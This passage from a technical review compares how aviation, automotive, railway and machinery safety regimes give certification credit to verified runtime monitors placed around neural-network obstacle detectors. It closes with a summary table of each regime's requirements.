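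According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept no learned components at level A or B, and at other levels only networks trained offline with labelled examples. It also does not allow the assurance level to be reduced simply because the learned component is part of a larger system.

The last limit can be read narrowly or strictly. On the narrow reading, a team cannot lower the detector's level on the grounds that the network is small or that other software surrounds it, but the level initially assigned can still reflect an independent monitor. The taxiing aircraft's detector could then have level C. On the strict reading, the detector takes the level of the hazard, here level A, regardless of any monitor, and EASA would not accept the design. A team should settle this with EASA before choosing an architecture.

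EASA wants monitoring in addition to learning assurance. Under its March 2024 guidance, the system should check during operation whether its input conditions are still within the approved limits and whether confidence in its output is high enough. EASA also requires training and procedures for users who are warned that a check has failed, and the warning must come early enough for them to act. A driverless shuttle has no such user, so the warning would have to trigger the fallback. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA expects extra safety measures where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, and that runtime monitors are among the methods under study as acceptable evidence.

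### The status of the European rules

These requirements are only guidance so far. EASA currently handles each application individually, through special conditions and documents that record the agreed evidence. EASA's paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities lists the steps towards general rules (EASA, 2026). On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2).

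The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal, which will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation, was still to come. Applicants therefore can't rely on final rules yet.

A taxiing aircraft without a pilot belongs to Level 3, advanced automation, which the proposal leaves out. No pilot remains to catch what the detector misses, so the question of the monitor cannot be avoided. EASA deals with Level 3 in a new draft of its concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent, and adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic). It is the last concept paper planned under EASA's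 current AI roadmap.

EASA already accepts the reasoning behind a monitor for software tools. Its paper of September 2026 suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For example, a team could search for a proof with an untrusted program and check it with a small verified one, as Bohrer and colleagues did. However, an engineer can check a proof before the vehicle moves, with all the necessary information, whereas a monitor has a tenth of a second and may not be able to detect the obstacle.

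### The FAA decides case by case

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024 but no detailed certification rules. It prefers to learn from real applications, starting with ones that can do little harm, and it records the agreed evidence for each in an issue paper. For its first approvals, the FAA considers only networks that do not change in service.

The best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm, and it has level D because it only gives advice. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that explains how such evidence can satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works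 for Collins, stress that no requirements were relaxed on the grounds that the network was only part of a larger program.

The case shows that existing procedures can accommodate a neural network. But this network approximates an algorithm that engineers can run to get the right answer for any input, and no comparable algorithm exists for detecting pedestrians in images. A poor recommendation also wastes fuel at worst if the pilot checks it, so the case is weak evidence of how the FAA would treat a detector whose misses can kill.

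In meetings with industry, the FAA has said it wants to know a trained network's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its operating conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data. For the shuttle, these would become requirements such as a maximum miss rate, a limit e on the distance error, and a list of the weather conditions that the recordings must include. The evidence must concern the network that flies. The FAA worries that the joint industry standard being prepared focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished product.

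The FAA also funds research into other approaches. In a report for the FAA on a learned system that aligns an aircraft with the runway, Paul, Prince and colleagues base their argument on Overarching Properties, three general claims that replace a long list of prescribed activities. The specified behaviour must be what people need (intent), the product must behave as specified (correctness), and anything else in the product must do no unacceptable harm (innocuity). A verified monitor could support the innocuity claim by limiting the effects of unexpected network behaviour. For the shuttle's detector, intent would be the difficult claim to establish, since nobody can fully specify which images contain a person. The report is research and doesn't commit the FAA to accepting such an argument.

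### The joint standard ARP6983/ED-324

Industry committees usually write a common standard that the US and European authorities then both recognise. For machine learning, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) describes the gaps in existing standards. The committee's planned standard is designated both ARP6983 and ED-324.

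SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describe the seventh draft of the standard, which the committee presented to the FAA in August 2025. The first edition covers only networks trained offline with labelled examples, and only up to assurance level C. A team must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and it can't use the standard if that assessment puts the component at level A or B. The draft treats the network and the data processing around it as one unit with its own requirements, tests and records.

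The level C limit applies to the component, not the hazard, so on paper a team could use ARP4754 to assign level A to the monitor and level C to the detector, then develop the detector under the new standard. This may be the most promising route for a monitored detector in an aircraft, but it depends on the monitor's independence, and EASA could block it by interpreting its ban on reduced levels strictly.

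The slides describe a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But they also equate safety in machine learning with performance above agreed thresholds. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 would then count as correct if its requirement allows that many misses. The designers have to handle those misses elsewhere in the system, which is an argument for a monitor even at level C. The draft treats sensors as hardware that fails at random. This suits a lidar that stops working, but not fog, which degrades the lidar and the camera at once.

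The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot. In August 2025 it planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but warned that the schedule could change. EUROCAE's web page for the group, *WG-114*, gives a later target of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was concerned the standard might come too late for its own rulemaking. A team that wants to rely on the standard should check which edition, if any, its authority recognises.

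### The traffic detector that EASA expected to approve

The most advanced test of these ideas concerns PilotEye, which the Swiss company Daedalean developed with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne. PilotEye uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft, including gliders and drones that transmit no signal. According to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, and EASA reviewed the system in parallel.

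Approval has taken longer than Daedalean hoped. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (June 2025) reported that the authorities had completed two of four planned audits and that Daedalean expected certification at level C by the end of the year. In October AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, still described the process as under way. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said an AI traffic detection system could receive approval early in 2026. CAPA doesn't name the system, but PilotEye fits the description.

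It is unclear whether either authority has since approved it. EASA's paper of September 2026 describes AI assistance for aircrew as something industry is exploring and mentions no approved product. This is only weak evidence against approval, because the paper deals with rules and research.

Public information about the application suggests that its safety argument does not use a verified monitor. The developers assure the network to its full assurance level, the authorities audit the process, and Soudain expects a continuous safety assessment once the system is in service. PilotEye supplements the traffic systems already on board and leaves the decision to the pilot. If it misses a glider, the pilot may still see it or receive a warning from another system. This backup weakens if pilots look out of the window less because they trust the new display. EASA cautions that people can rely too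 much on AI and that putting a human in the loop is not enough.

PilotEye has a pilot as a backup, but a driverless shuttle does not. If the authorities approve PilotEye, their decision would support using learned detectors to advise a pilot, but it would not settle whether a monitor can replace the pilot.

### The Runway Sign Classifier

Another way to reach level C is to use two redundant networks of different design. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues tried this in their 2023 study of the Runway Sign Classifier, which uses deep neural networks to find and read airport signs in camera images. They also controlled the training data more strictly than for an earlier version, which had aimed at level D.

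Using two independent networks follows the logic of ARP4754, which allows two independent parts to each have a lower assurance level than the function they support. A second network is attractive because, unlike a simple monitor, it can read the same signs as the first. If the networks disagree, the system can withhold its answer.

The two networks may not fail independently, because networks with different structures can still fail on the same faded or snow-covered sign. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than a lidar measurement, and a team would have to test how often both make the same mistake. EASA's limit on reduced levels could also rule out this approach, because both parts are learned. The study reports a research demonstration, not an approved product.

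### Road vehicles under ISO 26262

Road vehicle engineers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, where D is the strictest. QM ranks below A and requires only ordinary quality management. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) bases the level on how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and whether people can still avoid the harm.

ISO 26262 allows a team to split a safety requirement between independent elements. An ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. If one element performs the function and the other is its safety mechanism, the safety mechanism should get the higher level. This suits the shuttle well because the monitor could take ASIL D and the detector QM, so almost all the formal safety work would go into the monitor.

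The split is allowed only if each element can meet the original requirement on its own and the team has analysed what could make both fail together. For the requirement "the shuttle does not hit a person in its path", a monitor with its own lidar can meet both conditions for obstacles large enough for the lidar to detect with certainty.

ISO 26262 allows an ASIL D requirement to be split between two elements only if they are sufficiently independent and each can satisfy the requirement by itself. A monitor that relies on the detector's list of objects meets neither condition, because if a person is missing from the list, the monitor misses them too. The detector must then meet ASIL D in full, even if the monitor runs on a separate processor.

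The same reasoning applies to obstacles that the lidar monitor can't reliably find. Only the detector can see a person lying between two lidar beams, so the ASIL D requirement for that person falls on the detector. A team can't use a proof about upright obstacles to justify QM for the detector. The team has to split the requirement by type of obstacle, or find another way to protect people on the ground.

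### When nothing has malfunctioned

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a detector can miss a pedestrian even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It divides situations into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. The team has to make the known hazardous situations safe enough and search for the unknown ones until it can argue that few remain.

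Snow is a known problem for the shuttle, and the team can test how the detector and the monitor handle it. A pedestrian carrying a large mirror might be an unknown one. A verified monitor helps in both cases if its sensor still measures the right distance. ISO 21448 does not assign a fixed amount of credit for that help. The team chooses its own acceptance criteria and must show by analysis and testing that the complete vehicle meets them.

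ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI to these two standards. It covers the learned component's safety requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring in service, and it calls for an assurance argument that connects them. Conventional safeguards around the network can form part of the argument. But a team following ISO/PAS 8800 must still examine the detector, because the argument must explain which of the network's errors remain and how the rest of the vehicle deals with them.

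UL 4600, first published in 2020 and now in its third edition (2023), calls for a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists topics that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it does not prescribe an architecture or a number of test kilometres. The credit given to a verified monitor therefore depends on how much the argument can justify. The standard also calls for indicators that would show, once the product is in service, that a claim in the safety case is false. For the shuttle, one indicator could be the number of obstacles per month that the monitor finds and the detector misses.

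### Approval of automated vehicles

Complying with a standard supports an approval but is not itself an approval. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles that carry passengers in a defined area, such as shuttles. The manufacturer has to document its safety concept and safety management process. The authority audits both and tests the vehicle. The regulation gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion.

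The shuttle's top claim allows 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The claim would meet the indicative criterion if no more than 1 in 20 of these failures killed someone. To use this argument, the team would need injury data for impacts at up to 36 km/h, including those with children and elderly people. The calculation treats the monitor and the detector as one system, so the credit given to the monitor depends on its measured effect.

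WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle regulations, planned to vote in June 2026 on a regulation for automated driving systems. The draft requires manufacturers to produce a safety case, alongside an audit of their safety management, track and road tests, and reporting from vehicles in service. A regulation of this kind doesn't set a level for the detector or the monitor, so it relies on the authority's assessors to recognise a weak argument, such as one that multiplies two failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

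### Railways and machinery

Railway engineers have long used a design similar to a monitored detector. EN 50129, the European standard for safety cases in railway signalling, calls it reactive fail-safety. A single item may perform a safety function if an independent means quickly detects every dangerous fault and puts the system into a safe state. The 2018 edition requires evidence about how long it takes to detect a fault and reach the safe state, and about causes that could make the item and the independent means fail together.

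A verified monitor fits this pattern if the train can stop safely, but a detector fits it less well because a missed signal is usually not a fault that a self-test could find. The checker in the KI-LOK simulation would also have had difficulty meeting the requirement, because it sometimes rejected a correct "stop" signal.

For other industries, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes how AI can be part of a safety function. One option is to supervise the AI with conventional technology that keeps the system within safe limits. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Existing functional safety standards barely address machine learning, so the main benefit for a monitored detector would be a common vocabulary for robots, vehicles and industrial plants.

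The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Whether this includes a network that stays fixed after delivery is open to dispute. A conventional monitor could make the question less important. If a laser scanner and a verified program stop a robot before it reaches anyone, the manufacturer can argue that these perform the safety function and that the learned detector only helps the robot work efficiently. The argument fails if the manufacturer relies on the detector to detect people the scanner can't.

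### Should the effort go into the monitor or the detector?

The practical argument for concentrating on the monitor is strong. A team would need three billion hours of driving without a miss to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ missed obstacles per hour for the detector alone, and documentation about training can't replace that evidence. A proof about a small monitor is available now and remains valid when the detector is retrained. Money spent on the monitor may therefore reduce the risk more than the same money spent on documenting the network.

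At least one regulator recommends this approach. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), guidance for British military aircraft, advises designers to reduce the criticality of AI components as far as practicable, for example by using safety monitors developed with traditional methods. The authority considers it impossible at present to prescribe how to resolve the uncertainties of AI without such design measures.

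The same notice also supports the case for learning assurance. In it, the Military Aviation Authority requires clear performance targets for AI components, with evidence proportionate to the risk, and warns that testing is no substitute for proper development assurance. Supporters of learning assurance can add that a monitor's coverage depends on which obstacles the detector misses, as Terrosi and colleagues showed in their experiment. They can also point out that a detector's measured miss rate means little unless the test images were kept out of the training data, and that a proof about the monitor cannot show whether this was done.

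A short calculation shows how much each side is right. If the monitor resolves a share c of the detector's dangerous failures, then

highest acceptable detector failure rate = target rate / (1 − c).

For a target of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and a monitor with 99% coverage, the detector may fail dangerously at up to 10⁻⁴ per hour. A team can support that rate with 30,000 hours of driving without a miss. For a target of 10⁻⁹, the detector may fail at up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, which takes 30 million hours to support. In both cases, the monitor reduces the required testing by a factor of 100.

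Credit for the monitor is therefore justified for the kinds of failure it has been shown to resolve, and only with the current detector. Never allowing credit, as in the strict reading of EASA's limit, discourages designers from adding the safeguard that might help most. But ignoring the detector once a monitor is present would be worse, because nobody would then measure the misses that the monitor can't catch. Even at full credit, the team needs the data and test requirements of learning assurance to get a reliable value for either rate in the formula.

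EASA currently excludes learned components at levels A and B, the highest-risk uses, and the joint standard stops at level C. Supporters of monitors think these are the uses where a monitor is most valuable. The authorities can reply that a monitor with 99% coverage reduces risk by a factor of 100, while the acceptable failure rate is 10,000 times lower at level A than at level C. Closing that gap would take 99.99% coverage, which no experiment on monitored detectors has come close to demonstrating.

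### The regimes compared

| Regime | Credit for a verified monitor | What the team must still show about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4754 (aircraft systems) | Can lower the detector's level if the monitor is independent | Development to the remaining level, at least C for catastrophic hazards |
| DO-333 (formal methods) | Proof replaces some reviews and tests of the monitor | Outside its scope |
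| ASTM F3269 (runtime assurance) | High; the learned component can remain unassured | That the monitor recognises every dangerous output in time |
| EASA guidance and draft rules | Limited; monitoring is an addition to learning assurance | Full learning assurance, initially only up to level C |
| FAA, case by case | No general rule; no relief in the first published case | Evidence about the deployed network's errors, behaviour and data |
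| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft of August 2025) | None of its own; the system design sets the detector's level | Controlled data, training and tests, up to level C |
| UK Military Aviation Authority | Recommended as a way to reduce the detector's criticality | Performance targets and development assurance that match the risk |
| ISO 26262 | High if independent; the monitor can take ASIL D and the detector QM | Full ASIL for every obstacle the monitor can't find by itself |
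| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | According to its demonstrated effect | Known weaknesses, remaining errors and a search for unknown hazards |
| UL 4600 | As much as the safety case can justify | Evidence for each claim and indicators in service |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 and the draft UN regulation | Through the risk of the whole vehicle | Its part in the safety concept or safety case, with tests |
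| EN 50129 (railway signalling) | High if detection is fast and independent and stopping is safe | That the monitor detects its dangerous failures |
| EU Machinery Regulation | May keep the detector out of the safety function | Outside assessment if a self-evolving detector performs the safety function |
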